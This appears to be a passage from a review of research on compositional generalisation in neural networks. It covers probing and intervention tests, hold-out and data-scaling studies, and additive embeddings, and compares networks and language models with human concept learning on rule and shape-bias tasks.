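Lovering and Pavlick next tested for reuse, meaning that a single detector for "vertical" should work on vertical groups of any shape. They trained a layout probe on three classes that differ only in layout, such as the clean-edged ovals, and tested it on other shapes and strokes. They trained and tested shape and stroke probes in the same way. The probes were about 75% accurate on unseen classes, compared with chance levels of 33% for layout or shape and 50% for stroke. Accuracy was higher when the probes had trained on nearly all the classes.

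The modularity test removed one attribute from the embedding and checked whether the others remained. To remove layout, for example, the method finds the direction in the embedding that best separates the layouts, then removes the embedding's component along that direction. Afterwards the layout probe should do no better than guessing, while the shape and stroke probes should still work. The encoders mostly passed, but when the method had only a few classes to learn from, removing one attribute sometimes damaged another.

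For the causal test, Lovering and Pavlick removed an attribute in the same way but checked the classifier's class name instead of the probes. With layout removed, the classifier should confuse a "dax" with a "slup", which differs from it only in layout, but still distinguish a "dax" from a "blick", which has a different shape. Every encoder failed, because the names still matched the correct layout far more often than chance. Removing further directions made the names less accurate on every attribute, including those that should have been unaffected.

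### Information that a network has but does not use

An attribute is decodable if a probe can read it from a network's activations. The network uses the attribute if changing those activations changes its answer accordingly. An attribute can be decodable without being used. Suppose an embedding of the sixteen combinations of size, colour, shape and border has one number for each attribute and sixteen more that form a lookup table with one entry per combination. A colour probe might rely on the colour number, while the classifier that names the combinations relies only on the table. If an experimenter replaces the colour number with its average, the probe falls to chance but the names stay correct, because the classifier doesn't use that number.

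Lovering and Pavlick suggest that something similar happened in their encoders. An encoder may represent "oval" and "horizontal" separately but also have a code for horizontal ovals as a whole, and the class name may depend only on that code. They can't rule out that the removal was incomplete. Their method removes only information that a linear classifier can read, their main results come from removing a single direction, and they applied the method only to the encoder's final output.

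This is why the causal test is the hardest to pass. An encoder can pass the modularity test if it has a removable copy of each attribute that the probes rely on, but the causal test also requires the name classifier to rely on that same copy and have no other source. The causal test also reveals less about the three pretrained encoders, which had never learned the 18 names. Lovering and Pavlick added the name classifier, so a failure there means that two classifiers fitted to the same embeddings relied on different information. It doesn't show that the encoder doesn't use its own code for layout.

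Lovering and Pavlick also checked whether networks detect the attributes in early layers and combine them later. In most of the networks, accuracy on the class names was close to what combining the probes' answers would give, which fits this idea. But the errors on individual images didn't match. If a probe mistook an oval for a rectangle, the name classifier didn't reliably give the name for rectangles, except near the final layer. They call this inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing would also disagree.

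A probe shows only that activations and an attribute vary together. An intervention changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. For example, an experimenter could take the embedding of a small red circle, replace the part thought to encode colour with the same part of a blue object's embedding, and check whether the network's colour output changes to "blue" while its outputs for size, shape and border stay the same. If so, the replaced part affects the colour output. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have a second copy of the colour or the experimenter may have replaced the wrong part.

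### Transfer to new positions, shapes and orientations

Retraining is another way to look for knowledge that a network doesn't apply. Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022), in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on 8 × 8 grids that each contained one shape made of one to four joined squares. There were nine shapes and eight colours, and the network had to name the shape, its size (the number of squares) and its colour. They left something out of training, tested the network on it, and then trained the network on everything. They compared how many training steps this network and a new one needed to name the omitted shapes perfectly.

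| Left out at first | Shape accuracy | Size and colour accuracy | Steps, pretrained network | Steps, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the picture | chance | chance | 100,000 in the fastest runs | at least 600,000 |
| One of the nine shapes | 0% | 100% | 233,000 on average | 517,000 on average |
| Half of each shape's orientations | 73% | 100% | about 350,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The network failed on the missing half of the picture because of its design. Every grey background pixel has the value 0, so the connections from that half kept their random starting strengths throughout training.

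The 0% for an omitted shape is also unsurprising, because the network had learned never to give that shape's name. One value was missing from training altogether, so the result isn't a failure of compositional generalisation. The perfect scores for size and colour are more informative, because they show that an unfamiliar shape didn't disrupt the other two answers. The size scores are hard to explain for two of the nine shapes, though. Only one shape has a single square and only one has two, so leaving out either shape also removes its size from training.

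Huang and colleagues conclude from the faster retraining that the network had learned useful representations of shape and lacked only a way to apply them to new cases. But part of the speed-up may have come from changes in the connection strengths, which started between −0.01 and 0.01 in every network. Training on almost any task might have moved them into a range where learning is faster. The study did not pretrain another network on meaningless labels, which would have tested this. The 73% accuracy on new orientations is better evidence of useful representations, because the network reached it without retraining and guessing would give only 14%.

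### More images or more combinations

If a network fails on unseen combinations, one could train it on more images of the same combinations or on more combinations. Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh compared these options in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They arranged the n² combinations of two attributes, each with n values, in a square grid. Each value appeared in k training combinations, so training covered nk combinations and left n(n − k) for testing. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, there are eight training combinations and eight test combinations.

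They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with one linear classifier for each attribute. To give the networks the best chance, they chose when to stop each training run by its accuracy on the held-out combinations, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the networks were almost perfect on the training combinations but much worse on the three unseen ones. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. But in every image set, accuracy on at least one of the two attributes fell by no more than 17%.

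Training on four times as many images of the same combinations barely helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. The paper gives k = 1 for this experiment, which would make the result inevitable, because if each colour appears with only one shape, nothing in the training data distinguishes the two attributes. But k = 1 may be a misprint. The largest training set from 3D Shapes had 30,000 different images, and the three combinations of size and hue at k = 1 provide only 18,000, while the six at k = 2 provide 36,000. A similar experiment with photographs of real objects used k = 2 and also found no benefit from more images.

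Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones, even with the same number of images. The coloured digits came in ten colours, and every network trained on 60,000 images. Accuracy on unseen combinations was 66.0% with four colours per digit in training and 95.1% with eight. On FunnySprites, a set of irregular shapes, the network reached only 80.1% even after seeing each shape in 13 of the 14 colours. A vision transformer, a different type of network, reached 66.0% on the same test, and its accuracy fell to 57.3% with twice as many images.

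*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* also notes that leaving more combinations out of training makes the task harder, although in its design this reduces the number of training images too. Image generators likewise did better when trained on more of the combinations.

The data-scaling study then measured how decodable the attributes were by training new probes on the embeddings of all the combinations, including the held-out ones. With under 10% of combinations in training, the probes were less than 80% accurate and the original classifiers performed at chance on unseen combinations. Between about 25% and 75%, the probes were perfectly accurate, but the original classifiers reached only 60–80% on unseen combinations. Above 75%, the classifiers exceeded 90% on most image sets. The attributes therefore became decodable with a much smaller share of combinations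 in training than the networks needed to recognise them reliably in new combinations.

### Linearly factored embeddings

What changed above 75% was the arrangement of the embeddings. An embedding is linearly factored if it is the sum of one vector for each attribute value:

e(size, colour, shape, border) = v_size + v_colour + v_shape + v_border

Changing red to blue then adds the same vector to the embedding of every object, whatever its size, shape or border. Each attribute can affect many of the embedding's numbers, so this is a looser condition than giving each attribute its own number.

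To measure how nearly this holds, the researchers estimated a vector for each value by averaging over the images that contain it, and calculated

R² = 1 − Σ‖e − ê‖² / Σ‖e − ē‖²

where ê is the sum that the vectors predict and ē is the average embedding. An R² of 1 means that the embeddings add up exactly. The lookup table with sixteen numbers scores 4/15, or about 0.27, although every attribute is decodable from it. In the study, R² exceeded 0.8 once training covered more than 75% of the combinations, and the vectors for different attributes became nearly perpendicular.

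### How few combinations are enough

If embeddings are additive, a few of them determine the rest. Each embedding can be written as an overall mean plus one vector for each of its attribute values, with the vectors for each attribute averaging to zero. When an attribute has two values, one vector is the negative of the other, so each attribute contributes one unknown vector. Four attributes and the mean give 1 + 4 = 5 unknowns, so five well-chosen combinations determine all sixteen embeddings. With three values, each attribute contributes two unknowns, so 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 well-chosen combinations determine all 81. In general, k attributes with n values each require 1 + k(n − 1) combinations.

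The small red circle without a border (0000) and the four combinations that each change one attribute are a good choice of five. They give, for example:

e(1100) = e(1000) + e(0100) − e(0000)

e(1111) = e(1000) + e(0100) + e(0010) + e(0001) − 3e(0000)

The sum in the first line, for the large blue circle, does not hold for the pixels of these pictures, so an encoder has to create a representation in which it holds.

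Five combinations can also be a bad choice, even when they include all eight values:

| Combination | Size | Colour | Shape | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | small | red | circle | none |
| 1100 | large | blue | circle | none |
| 0010 | small | red | square | none |
| 0001 | small | red | circle | black |
| 0011 | small | red | square | black |

Size and colour always change together here, so the embeddings show only the combined effect of "large" and "blue". The last row adds no information, because the rows for 0000, 0010 and 0001 already determine it. These five rows determine the embeddings of the eight combinations in which size and colour match, but not those of small blue or large red objects.

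Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, describe exactly which combinations a training set determines. They write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every value of every attribute. A new combination is determined if its list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. They call the set of these combinations the discrete affine hull. Their theorem covers probability models with one additive term per attribute, and no guarantee is possible outside the hull.

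Of the 4,368 ways to choose five of the sixteen combinations, 3,008 (about 69%) determine the rest. Eight combinations can still fail to do so, for instance if they are the eight in which size and colour match, but any nine are enough. In larger spaces, random choices need more combinations than careful ones, but still only a tiny fraction of the total. Four attributes with 100 values each give 100 million combinations, and 397 well-chosen ones determine the rest. For random choices, Mahajan and colleagues' bound gives about 17,000 for a 90% chance of success, assuming that 100 values are enough for the bound to apply.

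The data-scaling study proves a theorem for two attributes with n values each. If the embeddings are linearly factored and the value vectors are sufficiently independent, two training combinations per value, or 2n in total, are enough to build a classifier that is correct on the whole grid. For the 14 shapes and 14 colours of FunnySprites, that means 28 of the 196 combinations. With two values per attribute, 2n is 4, which is the whole grid and leaves no unseen combinations to predict. Counting the unknowns gives 2n − 1 instead, or three of the four combinations. The proof treats its 2n equations as independent, although any one of them follows from the others. The conclusion still holds because the condition that each attribute's vectors average to zero provides the missing equation.

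These counts assume that the encoder already produces additive embeddings, so they don't show that five combinations are enough to train such an encoder. In the experiments, embeddings were close to additive only when training covered most of the grid.

### When a classifier still gets the label wrong

Even when embeddings are perfectly additive and the training set determines the embedding of an unseen combination, an ordinary classifier can mislabel that combination. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the small red circle is at (0, 0). If "large" adds (1, 0) and "blue" adds (−1, 1), the large red circle is at (1, 0), the small blue one at (−1, 1) and the large blue one at (0, 1).

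Suppose a linear classifier for size is trained on the first three circles and leaves the widest possible gap between large and small. Its boundary is where the first number is ½, so it labels the large blue circle small. A correct linear classifier exists, because the two numbers add up to 1 for both large circles and to 0 for both small ones. A probe trained on all four circles would find it. If "blue" added (0, 1) instead, at right angles to "large", the classifier trained on three circles would also label the fourth correctly.

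Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a general result of this kind for attributes with two values. They consider linear classifiers fitted by gradient descent to the embeddings of a fixed encoder, and two families of training sets. One family contains every set with just over half of the combinations. The other contains every set made up of a base combination and the combinations that differ from it in one attribute. For either family, if training on every set in it leads to correct labels and identical probabilities for all combinations, then the embeddings must be linearly factored, and the vectors for changes in different attributes must be at right angles. The converse also holds.

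The theorem requires exactly the same probabilities, so it doesn't show that an encoder must have this geometry if its classifiers are always right but differ in confidence. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is an idealisation and may hold only approximately in practice.

Some tasks need more than a sum over single attributes. Suppose the correct answer depends on colour for bordered objects and on shape for borderless ones. A network could add one term for each pairing of border with colour and another for each pairing of border with shape. It could then handle a bordered blue square after seeing bordered blue circles and bordered red squares. If blue had never appeared with a border, the network would not have learned the term for that pairing. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) distinguishes these two cases for tasks in which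 a context determines which feature matters.

A classifier with one output for each whole combination learns to give held-out combinations a probability of zero, because they are never the right answer in training. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four overlapping clusters of points, one of which is missing from training. An ordinary classifier divides the plane into three regions and assigns every point of the missing cluster to one of the other clusters. Their method scores each cluster by adding one learned term per attribute, then recalculates the scores as if all four clusters were equally likely, which recovers the fourth region.

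### Complexity Induction

*Complexity Induction* (August 2026) tests a classifier that faces the same difficulty. It has one output for each of the twelve combinations of shape and colour, two of which are missing from training. If each combination's embedding were the sum of a shape embedding and a colour embedding, six well-chosen combinations would be enough to determine all twelve. Training covers ten, but the ordinary classifier still scored 0% on the missing combinations in every run, despite being over 99% accurate on the familiar ones.

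The proposed remedy is to train on "mixed labels", which are partly wrong. An image of a red triangle is labelled mainly "red-triangle" but also slightly "red-circle", because the two names share a word. Before rescaling, the weight on "red-circle" is the number of letters in the shared word divided by the total number of letters in each distinct word in the two names, or 3/(3 + 6 + 8) = 0.18. This gives the outputs for missing combinations some training, although the network sees no images of them.

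A second experiment trained the encoder on ordinary labels, froze it, and then trained a new linear classifier on its embeddings with mixed labels. Two variants first trained the encoder on extra copies of images with false labels, chosen either by shared words or at random. The table gives average accuracy on the missing combinations, which were the first two in one version of the test and the last two in the other.

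| Training | Red circle | Yellow triangle | Green circle | Blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed labels for the whole network | 70.8% | 56.7% | 41.9% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary labels, then a new classifier | 70.7% | 83.8% | 74.3% | 10.4% |
| False labels by shared words, then a new classifier | 93.5% | 88.7% | 87.0% | 37.6% |
| Random false labels, then a new classifier | 55.4% | 67.0% | 58.3% | 29.5% |

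The third row is good evidence that the ordinary encoder had information its own classifier didn't use. Neither the encoder nor the new classifier was trained on images of the missing combinations, so this is a stronger test than a probe trained on every combination. The blue triangle is an exception, since 10.4% is barely above the 8.3% expected from guessing among twelve classes.

The benefit of false labels is less clear. The encoder trained for 200 passes through the data with false labels chosen by shared words, but for only 50 with ordinary labels, so the extra training may explain some of the gain. False labels chosen by shared words averaged 91.1% in one version and 61.4% in the other, compared with 61.3% and 43.4% for random false labels, which suggests that the choice of labels matters too. Random labels didn't always lower accuracy, and on the blue triangle they raised it from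 10.4% to 29.5%.

The method splits each class name at the hyphen, so the labels supply the division into colour and shape, although the paper presents the names as having no internal structure. The method also depends on spelling, so changing "red" to "crimson" would raise the weight in the example from 0.18 to 0.33 without any change to the images.

With 50 to 100 runs per condition, the averages for these tests are fairly reliable. But the study tested only two of the 66 ways to leave out two of the twelve combinations, and the two gave very different results. Individual runs with mixed labels also ranged from below 10% to above 90%. All the results come from one small network, so they are weak evidence about how well the method would work with other attributes or larger networks.

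## Comparisons with human concept learning

Hold-out tests measure whether a network extends an attribute as the experimenter intended. People have strong preferences among the rules that fit limited data, so another standard is whether a network generalises as people do. In this research, "human-like" has mostly meant either that the same rules are easy or hard for a network as for people, or that the network relies on the same attribute as people when several attributes predict the label.

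### How people search for a rule

In Bruner, Goodnow and Austin's task, people saw one card that fitted a hidden rule, then chose more cards and were told whether each one fitted. They tried to find the rule in as few choices as possible. McGlynn (1967), in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, describes the two basic strategies. People who scan test specific hypotheses, such as "red triangle", while people who focus test attributes by picking a card that differs from the first in one or a few of them. Scanning takes a lot of memory, which is one reason many people turned to focusing.

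Focusing works well for conjunctions. Suppose the hidden rule is "large and red" and the first card shows a large red square with a border. Making the square small or blue breaks the rule, but changing its shape or removing its border does not. Testing each change separately takes four more cards, which are enough to find the rule if it is a conjunction.

The same procedure fails if the rule is "large or red", because all four changed cards still satisfy it and none of the attributes seems to matter. The search has to start from a card that breaks the rule, such as a small blue circle without a border. Making that circle large or red changes the answer, while changing its shape or border doesn't. The cards that break the rule are both small and blue, so anyone who studies them is solving a conjunctive problem.

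*Conjunctive and Disjunctive Thinking in Children* (Snow, 1967) reports Bruner and colleagues' finding that adults searched efficiently for conjunctions but kept using the same strategies when the rule was a disjunction. A typical mistake was to propose whatever all or most of the positive cards had in common.

Snow gave similar problems to 97 children aged five to thirteen, who had to sort cards into two piles. In one conjunctive task, red squares followed the rule, and red circles and blue squares didn't. In the matching disjunctive task, red circles and blue squares followed the rule, and blue circles didn't. Both decks therefore contained one uniform group and one mixed group, so the tasks were logically equivalent. Children made more errors on the disjunctive tasks at every age. The gap stayed about the same from seven to thirteen, which gives little support to the idea that conjunctions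 are easier only because people get more practice with them through language and experience.

Part of the gap may come from the procedure, however. The experimenter started each task by showing one card that followed the rule. In the conjunctive task this card came from the uniform group, but in the disjunctive task it came from the mixed group and was less informative.

McGlynn compared how hard five kinds of rule were for pairs of people working together. From easiest to hardest, they were "A and B", "neither A nor B", "A but not B", "both or neither", and "exactly one of A and B". The cards had only two values per attribute, so "neither large nor red" is the same rule as "small and blue". Likewise, the three easiest kinds are all conjunctions, and "both or neither" of large and red is the same as "exactly one" of large and blue. Any real differences among the first three kinds, or between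 the last two, must come from something other than logical structure, such as how people put the rule into words.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) tested a wider range of categories. They used eight objects that varied in three two-valued attributes, and each category contained four of the objects. There are 70 ways to choose the four members. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) explain in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* that these reduce to six types, because many differ only in which attribute plays which role.

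The table gives an example of each type using size, colour and shape. Every object has three neighbours that differ from it in one attribute. The last column gives the average number of those neighbours that belong to the same category as the object.

| Type | Members in the example | Categories of this type | Neighbours in the same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | all small objects | 6 | 2 |
| II | small red and large blue objects | 6 | 1 |
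| III | small circles and red squares | 24 | 1.5 |
| IV | the small red circle and its three neighbours | 8 | 1.5 |
| V | the small red circle, small red square, small blue circle and large blue square | 24 | 1 |
| VI | the small red circle and the three objects that differ from it in two attributes | 2 | 0 |

People learned Type I fastest, then Type II. Types III, IV and V came next and were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest.

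Type II was surprisingly easy to learn. If people judged new objects only by their overall similarity to old ones, it should be harder than Types III and IV, because most of an object's neighbours are in the other category. Shepard and colleagues suggested that people attend selectively to some attributes. In the Type II example, a person can ignore shape and learn only how size and colour together determine the category, whereas Types III to VI require all three attributes.

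Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this explanation by having 288 participants classify patches of colour that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to separate. The order from easiest to hardest became I, IV, III, V, II, VI. This matches the last column of the table, where III ties with IV and II ties with V. The difference between II and V was not statistically significant. Learning was also slower overall than in the earlier studies, so something other than separability may have contributed to the change in order.

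Researchers can compare how quickly a network learns Type II and Type IV as a behavioural test, without using a probe. If the network learns Type IV faster, it may be relying on overall similarity, even if a probe can read all three attributes from its activations.

### Boolean complexity

Jacob Feldman explained the difficulty of rule concepts differently in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000). The Boolean complexity of a rule is the length of its shortest logical formula. As Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, summarise his finding, people have more trouble learning rules with longer minimal formulas. One way to measure length is to count the attribute values in a formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not":

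| Type | Shortest formula | Values in it |
|---|---|---|
| I | small | 1 |
| II | (small and red) or (large and blue) | 4 |
| III | (small and circle) or (red and square) | 4 |
| IV | (small and (red or circle)) or (red and circle) | 5 |
| V | (small and (red or circle)) or (large and blue and square) | 6 |
| VI | (small and ((red and circle) or (blue and square))) or (large and ((red and square) or (blue and circle))) | 10 |

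This count correctly ranks Type I as easiest and Type VI as hardest. But it gives Types II and III the same score, although people find Type II easier, and it separates Types III, IV and V, which people find about equally hard.

The result also depends on which operations a formula may use. If "xor", meaning that exactly one of two conditions holds, counts as a basic operation, Type II becomes "small xor blue". This formula has two values, which fits Type II's place in the human order of difficulty. But Type VI becomes "small xor red xor circle", which has only three values, so it would no longer be the hardest. A theory based on formula length therefore has to specify which operations are basic in human thinking.

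Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) compared many sets of basic operations that people might use to learn rules. They used 112 rules about objects that varied in size, colour and shape, with three values for each. Of these, 34 depend only on an object's own attributes, such as "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 need operations such as "every" or "some", because they compare an object with others shown at the same time, as in "the only blue object". Each person saw 25 sets of one to five objects, said which objects fitted the hidden rule, and then saw the correct answers.

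The models in this study were Bayesian. Each one starts with a probability for every rule it can build from its basic operations, and shorter rules usually start with a higher probability. After each set of labels, it updates them:

P(rule | labels) ∝ P(rule) × P(labels | rule)

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reports that such a model predicted people's answers very well for the 34 simpler rules and less well for the other 78. People may not use "every" and "some" the way the model does, or may not expect such rules in a task about sorting objects.

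### A network trained to prefer short rules

A neural network has no built-in list of logical operations, but training can give it a preference for short rules. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, took the preference from an earlier Bayesian model called Rational Rules. They used its grammar to generate 10,000 rules over four two-valued attributes, with short rules more likely than long ones. They then trained a network on these rules by meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ from which the network can learn a new rule quickly:

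minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ,test(θ − α∇Lᵢ,train(θ))

For each rule, the network takes a training step on up to 20 labelled examples. The training program then measures the network's error on all sixteen objects and changes the starting weights to reduce that error.

Marinescu and colleagues tested the network on a category that psychologists had already taught to people. Learners see nine of the sixteen objects labelled A or B, then classify all sixteen. No simple rule fits all nine labels, but "the first attribute is 0" fits seven. The table gives the probability of answering A for five of the objects.

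| Object | People | Rational Rules | Meta-trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 (trained, A) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 1111 (trained, B) | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0000 (new) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0111 (new) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 1010 (new) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Over all sixteen objects, R² with the human answers was 0.95 for the meta-trained network, 0.98 for Rational Rules and 0 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network is a weak comparison because, after its brief training, it still gave every object the same probability. A network trained until it reproduced the nine labels would have been a better test of what meta-learning adds.

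The meta-trained network also broadly followed the human order of difficulty on Shepard and colleagues' six types. However, Type II was harder than Type III for versions trained with about 12% or 27% of labels wrong, reversing the human order. The Rational Rules model showed the same reversal when it was set to assume that 27% of labels were wrong.

Marinescu and colleagues show that a network can be trained to prefer short rules, much as humans do. They didn't test whether ordinary training on images produces this preference. Their network also received each attribute as a separate input, so it didn't have to identify size or colour from an image.

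### Language models on the same rules

Loo and colleagues asked whether language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, already have such preferences. They tested several models on the 112 rules, replacing each picture with a phrase such as "medium blue rectangle". The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, by which point learners had seen most of the evidence.

| Learner | 34 simpler rules | 78 rules that need "every" or "some" |
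|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Bayesian model | 99.4% | 88.1% |

Both language models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Even the same version of GPT-4 scored differently when Loo and colleagues retested it in March 2025, getting 69.3% on the harder rules.

Learners with similar accuracy can use different rules. When Loo and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for its rule, its labels for the simpler problems agreed with that rule 96.3% of the time. But its final rule was logically equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of these problems, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model. For "circle implies blue", GPT-4's rule was "rectangle or triangle", which leaves out blue circles but fits 93% of the labels. GPT-4 did worst on the three "xor" rules, where its final rules fitted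 53% to 74% of the labels. For the harder problems, none of the rules it gave was equivalent to the true one.

To compare errors as well as successes, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B to predict the proportion of people who said yes to each object. On lists of objects not used in training, the tuned model explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, more than the Bayesian model. A version tuned on the correct labels was more accurate but explained only 57.6%, so the better fit came from learning people's mistakes as well as the rules.

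The tuned model might have learned tricks specific to each rule, since it had trained on other lists for the same 112 rules. Loo and colleagues checked by leaving 20 rules out of tuning, and the fit on those rules was about as good. But this test was easier than it seems, because their example of a left-out rule, "circle xor (not blue)", admits exactly the same objects as "not (circle xor blue)", which stayed in the tuning set. On two new rules about which colour is in the majority or minority, tuning made almost no difference.

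The better fit does not show that people think more like a language model than like a Bayesian one. Tuning changed more than 100 million of Gemma's parameters, about 2% of the total, which gave it far more freedom than the Bayesian model to match people's answers. The tuned model also scored around chance on "same colour as another object", which people learned. Loo and colleagues argue that the two models differ in some way that matters, but they can't tell whether the difference is in the basic operations, in how the models choose between rules, or in both.

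Wang and colleagues used numerical concepts to look for a preference for simplicity in language models, without tuning the models. They gave a model 20 examples of whether someone had "bnik" of the apples, then asked about a new case. The hidden meaning might be "fewer than 5", which has one operator, or "between 5 and 10", which has three. As the number of operators rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2-9B. The correlation between complexity and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96 across four models and was statistically significant for three.

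These correlations look stronger than they are, because each one uses only five averages and leaves out the variation among the 18 concepts behind each average. A simpler possible explanation for the decline is that, whatever the learner prefers, 20 examples leave more doubt about "between 5 and 10", which has two boundaries to locate, than about "fewer than 5", which has one. The study also used numbers in text, so it is at most indirect evidence about how a network learns rules from images of coloured shapes.

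### Which attribute a learner prefers

If every training object called "dax" is a red circle and every other object is a blue square, colour and shape predict the name equally well. Whether the learner calls a red square a "dax" then shows which one it relies on. Children usually extend an object's name to other objects of the same shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias.

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, studied how a network might acquire a bias towards shape. They showed a network a new object and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The network's choice was the object whose activations were most similar to the new object's. A simple network that received each attribute as a 20-digit code chose shape 35% of the time before training, colour 33% and texture 32%. A convolutional network, which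 works on images, chose shape 38% of the time, colour 42% and texture 20%.

Even an untrained network's preference for one feature over another depends on how the designer draws the images. Feinman and Lake stored texture separately from the red, green and blue values because drawing texture with those values made untrained networks prefer shape.

They then trained networks to name objects by shape, while colour and texture varied within each category. The table gives the proportion of shape choices for entirely new objects.

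| Network | Categories | Examples of each | Shape choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, attribute codes | none | none | 35% |
| Simple, attribute codes | 2 | 6 | 71% |
| Simple, attribute codes | 4 | 3 | 80% |
| Convolutional, images | none | none | 38% |
| Convolutional, images | 4 | 12 | 70% |
| Convolutional, images | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Convolutional, images | 32 | 3 | 74% |

This is roughly as little data as children needed in the experiment that Feinman and Lake took as their model. In that experiment, 17-month-olds learned four new names, each for two objects of the same shape, and after seven weeks they chose by shape nearly 70% of the time, though they had also seen many other objects in those weeks. But networks trained to name objects by colour acquired a colour bias, with even less data. The preference came from the labels, and the networks had no particular tendency to favour shape.

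In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested whether people's preferences change as easily. They built figures from coloured patches and taught people to sort them into five categories. Shape always competed with one other feature: the location of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure. Each experiment had 25 participants. The networks, already trained on photographs, learned from the same kind of images.

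When shape and a second feature both predicted the category perfectly, people relied on shape and ignored the second feature if it was patch location, segment colour or patch size. Tested on those features alone, they scored between 20% and 24%, where guessing gives 20%. When the second feature was the colour of the whole figure, 12 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. The networks relied more on the second feature than on shape in all four cases.

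Malhotra and colleagues then made shape predict the category in only 80% of the training images, while the other feature still predicted it in all of them. People continued to rely on shape over patch location, segment colour and patch size. When the other feature was the colour of the whole figure, the number of people relying on shape fell from 12 to 7. The networks came to rely almost entirely on the more predictive feature. Pretraining them on images designed to create a shape bias didn't prevent this, even when only the last layer could still change.

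Some features were hard for people to learn even without competition from shape. People's accuracy was 98.7% when the only clue was the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% when it was patch size, but it was at chance when the clue was segment colour or patch location. Telling people which feature to look for and giving them more time to look didn't help. The networks learned all four features. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that limited working memory is part of the reason people had difficulty.

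People did use colour when it covered the whole figure, so the main contrast was as much between global and local features as between shape and colour. Images of a single, plainly coloured shape would mostly not reveal this contrast, because size, colour and shape are all properties of the whole object. A designer could test for it by adding a small mark whose position predicts the label.

Malhotra and colleagues also cite work by Hermann and colleagues in which networks represented one of several predictive features and suppressed the others. A probe may therefore have difficulty reading an attribute from a network's activations if that attribute was redundant in training.

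### The same choices from different representations

Two learners can make the same choices for different reasons, as a lookup table and a factorised representation do on the training combinations. The order of difficulty is more informative than accuracy, but very different models can reproduce it too. ALCOVE, which Nosofsky and Palmeri used, has no logical rules and classifies new objects by comparing them with stored examples. It reproduces the human order for Shepard and colleagues' six types when it learns how much attention to give each attribute. Without attention learning, it reproduces the order for the colour patches and explains 94.2% of the variance in people's errors. Rational Rules, which represents categories as formulas, and Marinescu and colleagues' network also get close to the usual human order.

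A model can also have a high R² when its answers differ from people's. Loo and colleagues used the squared correlation, which ignores the scale of the answers. If a model's probabilities varied only between 0.45 and 0.55 while people's varied between 0.1 and 0.9, R² could still be 1.

Experiments on shape show how researchers can distinguish learners that seem to agree. Some networks trained on photographs can name about 40% of objects from their silhouettes, but they may do so without recognising shape as people do. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) found that the networks of that time picked up local pieces of an outline and did not appear to represent how the pieces fit together. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes a test in which researchers rearranged the parts of silhouettes that a network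 had already named correctly. This destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. A network that relies on those edges should still recognise the object, while one that relies on the overall shape should not.

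## Testing interpretability methods where the answer is known

A network's behaviour alone rarely shows which attributes it uses, so researchers apply interpretability methods to its activations. With photographs, nobody can check the results against a known answer. If a method indicates that a network recognises tigers by their stripes, that may be right, but the network may also rely on the orange fur or the grass in the background. With drawn objects, the designer decides which attributes determine the label and so knows at least part of the answer.

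### What the designer knows

*Kandinsky Patterns* proposed tests of this kind in 2019. Each image holds several separate objects that vary in shape, colour, size and position, and a pattern is the set of images that satisfy a stated rule. One rule requires two pairs of objects with matching shapes, with only one pair also matching in colour. An explanation of the pattern is another rule, so one can check it by looking for images that satisfy one rule but not the other. For example, "two pairs with matching shapes" is too broad because it admits images in which both pairs match in colour, while "two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour" is too narrow because it leaves out squares.

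Researchers can also compare an explanation with the true rule on all sixteen combinations of size, colour, shape and border. If the true rule is "blue or a circle" and the explanation is "blue", the two give different answers for the four red circles. The 2019 paper set three challenges for other researchers but didn't score any explanation method on them.

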